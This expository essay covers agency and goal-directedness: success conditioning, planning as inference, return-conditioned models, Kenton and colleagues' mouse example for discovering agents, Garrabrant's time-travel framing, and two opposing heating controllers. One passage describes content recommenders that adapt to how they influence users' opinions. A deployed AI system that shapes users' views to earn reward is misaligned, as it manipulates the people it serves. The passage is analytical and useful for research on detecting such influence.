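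Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves an exact formula for how much a system gains by copying success. For a single decision, the relative improvement is the squared ratio of the success rate's standard deviation across actions to its mean. Here that is (0.05 / 0.35)², or about 2%, which raises success from 35% to 35.7%. The same formula gives the pump's gain when the variation is measured across whole histories instead of actions. The variance of success is then 0.2275, of which only 0.0025 comes from the choice of action and the rest from luck, including the neighbour's answer. A policy that imitates successful actions "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it, so it gets about 1% of the pump's gain.

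Russo shows that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, and that when it fails to help, it hardly changes the behaviour. In his example, two options succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Copying successes from an even mix of the two raises the success rate by only 0.00005, which is 1% of the available gain.

The method also favours actions that were common in the records. If only a tenth of the people in the records had asked the neighbour, 13% of the successes would involve asking. A system that copied the most common successful action would work alone, even though asking works better.

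### Planning by assuming success

Researchers built planning methods on this kind of conditioning. In *planning as inference*, a planner assumes that things go well and infers which actions it would then have taken. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) traces the framework to a 2003 paper by Attias and notes the same flaw, that conditioning on the goal can implicitly assume good luck whatever the planner does.

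The standard version, which Levine (2018) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step a reward r that is zero or negative. Levine adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal, which is "yes" with probability exp(r). Conditioning on "yes" at every step weights each history by its ordinary probability times exp(total reward). This is a graded outcome pump with k(h) = exp(total reward).

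If every action has a certain effect, the weighting is harmless, because it favours the feasible plans with the highest reward. If chance plays a part, it makes the planner optimistic. The planner values an action at the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), and good results dominate that average. For example, one action always costs 1, while a gamble costs nothing half of the time and 100 otherwise. The gamble costs 50 on average, but the formula gives

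log(½ × e⁰ + ½ × e⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ −0.69

so the planner treats it as costing 0.69 and prefers it. Levine explains that the planner is in effect assuming some control over chance as well as over its own actions. His remedy is to hold the chances at their true values and let the inference change only the policy. The value of an action then depends on the plain average, and the gamble counts as −50. Levine admits that the fix is a bit unsatisfying because it departs from simply conditioning, though he shows that it is a known form of approximate inference.

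*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) has the planner infer a whole policy. It weights each policy by exp(average reward), so it averages over luck before taking the exponential. With a reward of 1 for moving the wardrobe and 0 for failing, this formula gives asking a probability of 52.5%, and the version with optimality variables gives 52.7%. The gap widens as the reward grows. With a reward of 100, Tolpin's planner asks more than 99.99% of the time, while the version with optimality variables asks only 57% of the time. Plain conditioning on success also gives 57%, and the two match because failures have almost no weight when the reward is this large.

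### Asking for a high score

The problem later reappeared in another form in neural networks. The Decision Transformer (2021) learns from records of past behavior to predict the next action, given the situation and the *return*, the total reward still to come. The user then requests a high return and lets it act.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example with three actions that appear equally often in the records. The first always pays 1, the second pays 1 half of the time but averages −2.5, and the third never pays exactly 1. Among records with a return of 1, two thirds therefore show the first action and one third show the second. A system that copies the actions in those records averages −0.17, however much data it has, although it could get 1 every time by always choosing the first action.

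This doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee. Copying these records raises the chance of a return of exactly 1 from 1/2 to 5/6, but that chance is a poor proxy for the average return. Russo finds that asking for a return above some threshold can help up to a point, because it may separate good actions from bad ones more sharply than the average does. Very high thresholds, however, favour volatile actions with poor averages.

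Paster and colleagues prove when conditioning on a goal reliably achieves it. Given the events and actions so far, learning that the goal will occur must not change the forecast of what the environment does next. The wardrobe example fails this test because learning of success raises the forecast for the neighbour's answer from 0.4 to 1. Their method, ESPER, sorts records into groups that carry no information about luck and conditions on each group's average return. For the wardrobe, the groups would be "asked", with an average of 0.4, and "worked alone", with 0.3. Conditioning on an average of 0.4 would then lead to asking every time.

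They also tested the method on Connect Four, against an opponent that fails to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the records came from a player that always used that column, so its wins presumably depended heavily on the opponent's lapses. ESPER averaged 0.99, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. The paper gives the best score for ordinary return-conditioning as 0.8 in its results table but 0.2 in its text, so the size of ESPER's advantage is unclear.

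An opponent can also change its behaviour, which makes even an accurate average unreliable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) describes a game in which a player can take a safe 8 or a risky action. After the risky action, one reply by the opponent leads to 15, and the other leads to 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1, if the player continues well. The risky action is worth 10.5 on average against the random opponent in the records, but only 6 against an opponent that sees the move and picks the worse reply. Tang and colleagues therefore condition on the opponent's worst reply and average only over chance.

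### Actions as interventions

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace the mistake to treating one's own actions as evidence. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model is trained on records of the expert's choices and prizes, but isn't given the prize's location before it acts. It opens a box at random, then infers that the prize is inside because the expert would have opened that box only if it were. The model therefore predicts a win with certainty, although its real chance is 1/2.

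The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about their causes, and to treat only what comes from outside as evidence. Ortega and colleagues extend this diagnosis to goals, arguing that a planner that picks a goal and then conditions on it gives itself false information about hidden facts, such as whether the neighbour is free today. If the planner treats each action as an intervention, it gets P(success | do(ask)) = 0.4 and P(success | do(alone)) = 0.3. It still has to choose the action with the higher probability, since a correct forecast doesn't by itself select the better action.

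Ortega's web page *Measure-Theoretic Causality* describes an observation as a filter on a robot's possible lives. The outcome pump would be a physical machine that applies such a filter. The distinction between observing and intervening still matters for recent systems. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents built from several interacting modules can accurately predict what follows an action and still get the action's effect wrong, because hidden factors influence both the action and what follows it.

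*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and argues that a rational agent should sometimes use what its own action reveals about others. If the neighbour were a copy of the person asking, that person's decision to cooperate would be good evidence that the copy would cooperate too. This argument applies only if the agents really are similar. The wardrobe example includes no such similarity, so the optimism there is an error.

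### Selection by past consequences

Copying success works better when people do it repeatedly. If each generation of wardrobe movers copies the successes of the one before, every round multiplies the odds of asking by 0.4/0.3, so from an even start about 95% ask after ten rounds. The success rate approaches 40% but doesn't exceed it, because each generation inherits the habit of asking but must still find out whether the neighbour agrees. Russo shows that if a learner collects new records after every small adjustment, this procedure becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. He also warns that repetition can stall if the learner stops trying some of its options.

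Natural selection has the same form, with a trait's average reproductive success in place of the success rate. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky writes that natural selection reasons about consequences only in a loose sense, because it depends on consequences that actually occur. Polar bears have thick fur because thick fur kept earlier bears warm.

Past success is a worse guide when others are adapting too. Meulemans and colleagues make this objection to learning by the psychologist Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, which amounts to doing more of what worked before. If the neighbour gets tired of requests, the chance of agreement might fall in a straight line from 0.4 when almost nobody asks to 0.2 when everybody does. Copying success would then lead half the movers to ask, and both methods would succeed 30% of the time, which is no better than if nobody had ever asked.

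In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright defined function in terms of this kind of selection. On his account, Z is a thing's function if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only the pumping is a function. For the same reason, making Filan richer is not a function of his liver. Wright's "because" refers to what earlier hearts or livers did, so causes still come before their effects.

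Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's definition in 1976 with the example of a hose that leaks poisonous gas and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, so the definition seems to make knocking him out its function. The working definition of steering has the same problem, since the leak keeps the scientist unconscious and would have ended if the gas had been harmless. Later accounts avoid the problem by requiring a history of selection among competing variants, which bears' fur has and the hose lacks. On those accounts, any steering belongs to the lineage over many generations, since a polar bear born in a hot country still grows thick fur even if it makes the bear uncomfortable.

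## A mouse on ice: behaviour that changes when its consequences change

A polar bear that grows up in a hot country keeps its thick fur, but it can still walk into the shade. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on this kind of change in behaviour. In *Discovering Agents*, an agent is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm, for example, sets its price to maximise profit, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Mr Jones also meets the definition, but the rain-sensor valve doesn't. The underlying idea comes from Dennett, who held that agents are moved by reasons.

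### The mouse's odds

In the paper's simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. Either it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there instead:

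P(cheese | do(right)) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds in the remaining 30% of cases. The table shows how other odds change the best choice.

| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
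| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% |

If someone reverses the cheese odds, a mouse that knows about the change switches to the left and still succeeds 70% of the time, while a clockwork mouse that always goes right drops to 30%. Reversing the ice also makes the informed mouse switch, and reversing both brings it back to the right. But if the chance of cheese on the right only falls from 0.9 to 0.6, right is still the better choice, so the informed mouse still goes right, and an observer who tried only that change would see no difference between it and the clockwork mouse.

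Under the original odds, the two mice differ only in consequence-dependence. For both, setting the choice to right instead of left raises the chance of cheese by 40 percentage points. Both have an outcome shift of +0.2 relative to a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin.

### Changes before and after the policy

An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. It cannot show that the mouse's policy depends on the odds, because the odds are numbers inside the equations. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every ordinary, or *object-level*, variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese odds, q, and the mechanism for the choice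 is the mouse's policy. Arrows can then run between mechanisms, in this case from p and q to the policy.

Causal modellers commonly assume that there are no such arrows, so that changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way however mountainous a country is. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an agent's policy, which changes when the mechanisms that matter to the agent change.

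Their graphs are a variant of those in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which combines causal models with game theory. Hammond and colleagues distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, made before agents choose their policies, from *post-policy* interventions, made afterwards. Agents can adapt only to pre-policy interventions. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable, while a post-policy intervention sets an object-level one. Laying a different kind of lawn in Jones's garden before the season is a pre-policy intervention, and dyeing the grass one afternoon is a post-policy one.

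Suppose the mouse returns to the same three squares every day and can learn only from earlier days. A mechanism intervention changes the odds on every day, so the mouse has time to adapt, whereas an object-level intervention changes something on one day, after the mouse has settled into a routine. To measure the mouse's policy, an experimenter has to watch many trials after the mouse has finished learning.

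Even a very simple learning rule produces adaptation. Suppose a second mouse goes back to yesterday's side if it found cheese there and tries the other side if it didn't. Going right works with probability 0.7 and going left fails with the same probability, so the mouse goes right on 70% of days. It gets the cheese on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of all days. The table compares this mouse with two others when someone permanently reverses the cheese odds without warning.

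| Mouse | Success before the reversal | On the first day after it | Once there has been time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns which side is better and always goes there | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Follows yesterday's result | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Clockwork, always goes right | 70% | 30% | 30% |

On the first day, the best learner and the clockwork mouse do equally badly, so a post-policy intervention, which shows only what a settled policy does in new conditions, can't distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring adaptation by both its speed and its effectiveness, which don't always go together. The mouse that follows yesterday's result adapts within a day, but it never does as well as a mouse that works out the odds.

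If several agents are present, some may know about a change while others don't. Earlier work assumed that either all of them knew or none did. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to cases where only some know. It shows that any intervention can be built from four operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. If two mice shared the squares and only one learned of the new cheese odds, the change would be pre-policy for that mouse and post-policy for the other.

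### Finding the decision and the goal

Suppose an experimenter can measure and set all six variables (the choice, the position, the cheese and their three mechanisms) but doesn't know which is a decision or which is a goal. Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 tests each of the thirty ordered pairs of variables. It holds the other four variables fixed, changes the first variable in the pair, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second's probabilities change. For the mouse it draws seven arrows: from choice to position, from position to cheese, from each mechanism to its own variable, and from the ice and the cheese odds to the policy.

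These arrows show that the mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese odds, but the ice presumably matters to it only because slipping affects whether it eats. Algorithm 1 therefore also labels some arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from a variable's mechanism to a policy is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- The policy still responds to the mechanism after the experimenter removes all the variable's effects on other things.
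- The policy stops responding once the experimenter removes all the effects of the decision itself.

The experimenter has to remove these effects by changing mechanisms, so that the agent knows about it.

The arrow from the cheese odds meets the first condition because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model. To check the second condition, the experimenter puts the mouse on a random side whatever it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to change its policy when the cheese odds change, so the arrow is terminal. To check the first condition for the arrow from the ice, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse lands. An informed mouse then ignores the ice, so this arrow fails. If the mouse also enjoyed being on the right for its own sake, it would still respond to the ice, and the algorithm would label this arrow terminal too.

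Algorithm 2 uses the labels to describe agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a goal, or *utility*, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the choice is the decision, the cheese is the goal, and the position is neither. The algorithms would find no arrow from the grass's mechanism to the policy of the Jones who waters only for the hiss of the spray, so green grass would not count as his goal.

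The same analysis can reveal influence that a simpler graph does not show. One proposal for content recommenders was to reward them for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, which would supposedly give them no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers fit the prediction model to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes the predicted clicks, and so the policy that training produces. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign of goal-directed influence.

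In comments on his team's online summary of their paper, Zachary Kenton estimates that the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. His estimate seems to cover only the pairs of variables. The algorithm as written may also have to try many combinations of settings for the other variables, and the number of combinations grows much faster. His co-author Tom Everitt considers practicality almost irrelevant because he thinks the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts.

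### What the proof assumes

*Discovering Agents* proves in Theorem 1 that the two algorithms identify all decisions, goals and agents correctly under five assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every agent chooses the best policy for its goals in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms. To do this, the agent must find out about the changes. A mouse that could not learn that the cheese had moved would look like a clockwork mouse. The mouse that follows yesterday's result also violates the assumption, since it would get more cheese by always going to the better side. But its behaviour changes with the odds, so an experimenter could still detect that it responds to them.

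Agents must also break ties consistently. Once the experimenter puts the mouse on a random side, both choices are equally good. If the mouse still happened to switch its choice whenever the cheese odds changed, its policy would seem to respond to the odds even though its choice had no effects. The arrow would fail the second condition, and Algorithm 2 would miss the decision.

The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. If the chance of landing on the chosen side and the chance of cheese on the right could never fall below 1/2, going right would never be worse than going left, so the mouse would have no reason to switch, however much it cared about the cheese.

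A further assumption is that terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions. Without it, the algorithm can find decisions where there are none. For example, if the effect of warmth on survival changes, the thickness of a species' fur changes over many generations. Given an experiment long enough to capture this, the algorithm would label fur thickness a decision, which is correct only if natural selection counts as an agent.

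The remaining assumption is that every agent can affect its own goals and that different agents don't share a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that has the same goal as the person it helps but isn't told the person's preferences. Algorithm 1 draws the right arrows, but Algorithm 2 reports only one agent. In another example, one agent's decision affects only the other agent's goal, while its own goal depends on what the other does. Algorithm 2 labels this agent's decision and goal as ordinary chance variables. The agent could still benefit from its choice of policy if the other agent responds to that policy, as the case of two heating controllers will show.

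Ryan Carey raised a more basic difficulty in a comment on the online summary. To apply the definition to a physical system, someone has to decide what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of the policy's effects. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

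Everitt replied that repeated trials provide a natural division between object-level variables and mechanisms. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he sees it, like the ant's behaviour, as reflecting a decision by evolution. He wants a separate concept of "proper agents", which can adapt without the process that made them. A human would qualify, but the ant probably wouldn't. His reply explains how to classify reflexes better than it addresses Carey's worry about representations, since evolution can shape a reflex without anything in the animal representing the result.

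### "Agency is time travel"

The arrow from the cheese odds to the mouse's policy seems to point backwards in time, since the mouse chooses before it gets any cheese. Kenton and colleagues see a close match with a definition by Scott Garrabrant. In *Saving Time*, a 2021 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he writes that "agency is time travel". An agent chooses its actions by modelling their future consequences, so in one sense the consequence causes the action.

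Garrabrant wants to remove the loops that appear when people reason about agents; he isn't proposing that signals travel into the past. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor fills some boxes according to what it expects a person to choose. Physically, the choice comes after the boxes are filled, but the person may want to reason as if it came before. A similar loop arises when two programs cooperate because each can prove that the other will.

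He proposes solving this by separating an abstract version of a thing from the detailed version. An abstract model of the consequences comes before the action, which comes before the physical consequences. For the mouse, "the cheese is usually on the right" comes before the choice, and eating a particular piece of cheese comes after it. There is no loop, because what influences the choice is different from what follows from it.

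Standard causal graphs have trouble with this solution because an abstraction is a function of the details, so the natural arrow runs from the details to the abstraction, the opposite of the order Garrabrant wants. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, show a related problem with averages. Suppose a mouse remembers where the cheese was on each of the last ten days, counts how often it was on the right and usually bases its choice on the count. If we know the count, the full record doesn't help us predict the mouse's choice, and if we know the record, the count doesn't help either. In a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the record and the count are both irrelevant to the choice, which is false. So no causal graph of the three variables captures exactly the right relationships.

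Their alternative starts from several independent sources of randomness, whose possible combinations make up the sample space. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of sources that determines it. One variable comes strictly before another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's. For the mouse, the sources could be the season's ice, the season's cheese odds, today's slip and today's placement of the cheese. If the mouse learns about the ice and the odds before choosing a policy, the histories are as follows.

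| Variable | Sources that determine it |
|---|---|
| The cheese's usual side | cheese odds |
| The mouse's policy | cheese odds, ice |
| The mouse's position today | cheese odds, ice, today's slip |
| Whether it eats today | cheese odds, ice, today's slip, today's placement |

Each variable comes strictly before the one below it. The abstract fact about the cheese comes before the policy, and the policy comes before the meal, as Garrabrant proposed.

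Kenton and colleagues explain the apparently backward arrow with a learner that repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. Their derivation can be applied to the mouse over two days. The first day's cheese odds affect whether the mouse eats that day, which affects its policy on the second day. If one leaves the first day's choice and meal out of the graph, a direct arrow remains from the first day's odds to the second day's policy, pointing forwards in time. If one then merges the two days' odds into one variable and the two days' policies into another, the arrow from the odds to the policy looks backward only because the graph no longer shows which day each came from.

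Like Jones, a mouse that plans acts on a forecast of the consequences, and it does so even when the forecast is wrong. If an experimenter falsely convinces the mouse that the cheese has moved to the left, the mouse goes left and gets the cheese only 30% of the time.

### One thermostat

One objection to the time-travel phrase is that a thermostat responds to the present difference between the room's temperature and the dial setting. If the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is colder, the thermostat turns on the heat. If somebody has left a window open on a freezing night, the room may never reach 20 degrees, but the thermostat keeps heating because its future success or failure doesn't affect what it does now. According to this objection, the same is true of people, because their present ideas about the future cause their actions. If they don't know about the open window, they carry out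 their plan to heat the room and it fails.

This is correct about the physics, and Garrabrant's proposal is compatible with it, since the abstract model of the consequences exists before the action. But a thermostat's behaviour can still depend on the results of its earlier behaviour. Suppose the room is at 17 degrees. A heater that warms it by 3 degrees an hour runs for one hour before the thermostat turns it off, while a heater that warms it by 1 degree an hour runs for three. A timer would stop either heater after a set time, such as one hour, which would leave the room with the weaker heater at 18 degrees. The thermostat keeps the weaker heater on for longer because its sensor measures the effect of the earlier heating. The rain-sensor valve in Jones's garden gets no such feedback, because it measures the rain and not the grass.

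Kenton and colleagues' example involves a more drastic change, in which the heater is rewired to cool the room. The thermostat leaves it on, and the room gets colder still. The rule "turn it on below 20 degrees" stays the same although it now has the opposite effect. The thermostat is therefore consequence-dependent if its behaviour is taken to be its pattern of heating over an evening, which depends on the results, but not if its behaviour is taken to be the rule.

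In the working sense of the word, a thermostat steers towards 20 degrees over an evening. It compensates for a weak heater or a cold night, but not for a heater wired in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues measure a system's robustness by the range of changes to which it adapts appropriately. By that measure, the thermostat is more robust than a timer and much less robust than a person with a heater switch. If the system includes the thermostat's designers, who would reverse its rule if they knew about the rewiring, the range is much wider, but adapting takes as long as designing a new thermostat.

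Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. Training in a different environment would usually produce a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. The finished policy generally isn't one, because it no longer changes when its actions start to have different effects.

The mouse that follows yesterday's result always uses the same rule, "stay after cheese, switch after none". It adjusts to reversed odds because yesterday's result is one of the rule's inputs. A trained network with a record of its earlier trials could do the same without further training. MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt, which is also a form of adaptation after training. The same mouse behaviour can be described as a single fixed policy that takes yesterday's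 result as an input, or as a new policy each day that yesterday's result determines. The mouse adapts only under the second description.

### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this kind. They describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and say that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. A *reference frame* is a set of choices that settles whether a system has each of these four properties.

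The boundary's dependence on a frame is the easiest to see. A stick in someone's hand could be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the source of an action depends on which variables are in the causal model. Goals depend on a frame because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing that, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. So an observer needs a standard for which goals are meaningful. Adaptation depends on a frame because an observer can count any change in a system's output as adaptation, or only a change in the rule behind it, as the mouse with yesterday's result illustrates.

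In the original mouse example, the labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the policy still responds to the ice, but no variable downstream of the mouse's position explains why. The algorithms therefore label the position as the goal, and the mouse appears to want to be on the right. If the model leaves out the choice but keeps the cheese, the algorithms label the position as the decision.

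The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In one kind of reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions using the predictions of a *critic*, which estimates the reward of each action. With everything else held fixed, the critic responds to changes in how actions affect the world, and the actor responds to changes in the critic's predictions, so the algorithms find two agents with different goals. A model with fewer variables has one agent, which pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. They reject a third, which includes the critic's prediction but does not treat the actor as an agent, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

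These examples don't fully support Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The model without the cheese wrongly predicts that the mouse will keep going right after the cheese moves to the left. The fuller model predicts the switch correctly, which is a good reason to prefer it. Abel and colleagues suggest that frames could be chosen for their power to predict or explain, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof of their main claim to later work. Once the variables and the standard for adaptation are settled, an experiment can show whether a mouse switches sides. Kenton expects that coarser models will usually give the same result on whether any agency is present, even if they differ on the number of agents. This can't hold for every model, since one that leaves out all the effects of the mouse's choice contains no agent.

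### What starts an act

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object to describing agents from the outside at all, and list Kenton and colleagues among those who do so. They argue that predicting a system's behaviour is different from finding the mechanism behind it. A theory of agency should explain the difference between an act and something that merely happens, so it must identify what initiates the act. When someone raises an arm, one can trace the movement back to muscles, motor neurons and then the motor cortex, with no obvious place to stop.

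Their own model has two levels. At the lower level, feedback adjusts physical quantities such as the states of neurons in order to reduce an error. At the upper level, a list of symbols specifies the equation that defines the error, and this list changes according to a law of its own. In simplified notation, with x for the physical state, c for the list and w for other influences on it, the two laws are

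next x = p(x, error(x, c))

next c = P(c, w)

When the second law changes the list, the error changes too, and the lower level starts moving to reduce it. Ohmura and colleagues identify this change in the list as the start of an act. The separate law is essential to their argument because they prove that if the upper level depended only on x, one could rewrite the first law without mentioning the upper level, which would then have no causal effect of its own.

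The same argument seems to undermine their solution. A brain or a machine has to store the list physically. If x includes the physical state of that storage, one can apparently rewrite the laws without c as well. Ohmura and colleagues maintain that the list can change independently of the lower level without violating physical laws, but they build this independence into the model by leaving the list out of x. They also acknowledge that it is not yet fully clear how a system would determine meaningful goals for itself.

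Their criticism does identify a gap in Kenton and colleagues' test, which can't distinguish between the processes that might cause a mouse's behaviour. A mouse that plans and a mouse that repeats whatever worked yesterday both switch sides when the cheese moves. But moving the cheese is enough to find out whether a mouse's behaviour depends on where the cheese is, even if we don't know what in its brain initiates each step.

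## Two heating controllers with different targets in one room

Cheese does not react when a mouse changes sides, but a rival might. Trim remarks that when opponents have similar ability, both influence the outcome but neither steers it. A hypothetical room with two temperature controllers is enough to test this claim.

Controller A runs a heater that can add up to 5 degrees, and controller B runs a cooler that can remove up to 5. The room is at 20 degrees when both are off. If a and b are the two settings, each between 0 and 5, then

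temperature = 20 + a − b

A's target is 25 degrees and B's is 18. Each uses the setting that brings the room closest to its own target, given what the other is doing. A runs its heater at 5, because even then the room can't get warmer than 25. B would then need to cool the room by 7 degrees to reach 18, so it runs its cooler at its maximum of 5. The room stays at 20, the same temperature it would be without either controller.

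This is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means neither controller can do better by changing only its own choice. The room would fall to 19, further from A's target, if A turned its heater down by a degree, and would rise to 21, further from B's, if B did the same with its cooler.

Both controllers are consequence-dependent. If a heatwave raises the starting temperature from 20 to 30, B still cools as much as it can, which brings the room down to 25. A switches its heater off because the room is already at its target. A heater with a stuck switch would keep running and hold the room at 30. On an ordinary day, A and the stuck heater both run at full power, so nobody could tell them apart.

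### The room without A

The size of A's effect on the temperature depends on what happens to B when A disappears. If both controllers disappear, the room is still at 20, so A seems to have no effect. If A disappears and B's cooler stays at 5, the room falls to 15, so A's effect is 5 degrees. If B readjusts, it turns its cooler down to 2 and the room reaches B's target of 18, so A's effect is only 2 degrees.

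The table gives the same calculation for B. It also covers a room in which A has a stronger heater, with a limit of 7. That room settles at 22 degrees, because both controllers still run at full power.

| What happens in the comparison | A's effect | B's effect | A's effect, stronger heater | B's effect, stronger heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both controllers disappear | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| One disappears, the other's setting stays frozen | +5 | −5 | +7 | −5 |
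| One disappears, the other readjusts | +2 | −5 | +4 | −3 |

The first row is a poor measure of either controller. Its baseline is an empty room, so it measures the pair's joint effect and doesn't show what each controller contributes. With the stronger heater, using it would mean attributing 2 degrees of warming to B's cooler.

The last row has a different problem. In the original room, it makes B look more than twice as effective as A, although their machines are equally strong. This happens because B's target is close to 20, so B stops cooling early when A is gone. If B's target were 16, the room would still end at 20 with both controllers running, but B would cool it to 16 without A. A's effect would then rise from 2 degrees to 4, even though A had done nothing differently.

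The *Shapley value*, a compromise from cooperative game theory, averages a player's effect over all the orders in which the players could arrive. A warms the room from 20 to 25 if it arrives first and from 18 to 20 if it arrives after B, so its average effect is +3.5. The same calculation gives −3.5 for B. These values treat the two controllers equally and add up to the pair's effect of zero, but they still depend on B's target. If that target were 16, they would be +4.5 and −4.5.

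There is no single correct baseline for measuring A's influence. Holding B's cooler at its present setting shows how much A's heater contributes at that setting, while letting B readjust shows how the room would change if A were permanently removed. Any score in bits of optimisation power would require the same choice of baseline.

Readjustment also requires B to find out whether A is on. If B wrongly believed that A was off, it would set its cooler to 2, and the room would be at 23 until B checked a thermometer. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend multi-agent influence diagrams to players who have different beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs.

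### When one controller's best setting depends on the other's

A's best setting is 5 whatever B does. B's best setting is a + 2, up to its limit of 5, so B needs to know what A is doing. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, call one decision *strategically relevant* to another if changing the rule for the first can stop some rule for the second from being the best. In the room, A's decision is strategically relevant to B's, but not the reverse.

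In Koller and Milch's own example, Alice wants a view of the ocean from a new patio, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks it. She can poison the tree, and Bob can call a tree doctor if it looks sick. Alice needs to know how Bob would respond to a sick tree before she can decide whether to poison it. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's rule, because he can see the tree's condition, and his decision depends on that rather than on how the tree became sick.

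They test for relevance using only a diagram of the game. The diagram has arrows from each decision to whatever it affects, including the players' payoffs, and arrows into each decision from whatever the player can see at the time. To test whether player B's decision is relevant to player A's, they add a variable that stands for B's decision rule. B's decision is relevant if this variable could still help predict the payoffs A can affect, once A's own choice and everything A can see are known.

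For the two controllers, the test detects relevance in both directions, since both settings affect the temperature and the temperature determines both payoffs. This result is wrong about A, because the diagram doesn't show the limits on the machines. Koller and Milch prove that the test detects every case of relevance, and that whenever it gives a positive result, some game with the same diagram has that relevance. The room with the stronger heater is such a game, because A needs only 5 degrees of heating there if B's cooler is off, but all 7 if the cooler is at 2 or more.

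Relevance also depends on what the players can see. If B could read A's setting before choosing its own, B's best setting would no longer depend on A's rule, but A's best setting would depend on B's rule. Suppose B's rule was to cool at full power if A's setting was above 4 and otherwise to stay off. A would then do best with a setting of 4, which gives 24 degrees, instead of 5, which gives 20.

Koller and Milch wanted to find equilibria faster by breaking large games into smaller ones. Hammond and colleagues use relevance in their causal games to work out the effects of interventions. They extend it from decisions to other features of the game, such as the room's starting temperature, and to players who don't choose their best response. They also distinguish interventions made after the players choose their policies, which correspond to freezing B, from interventions made before, which correspond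 to letting B readjust.

| A's heater setting | Room if B's cooler stays at 5 | B's best setting | Room if B readjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2 | 18 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| 4 | 19 | 5 | 19 |
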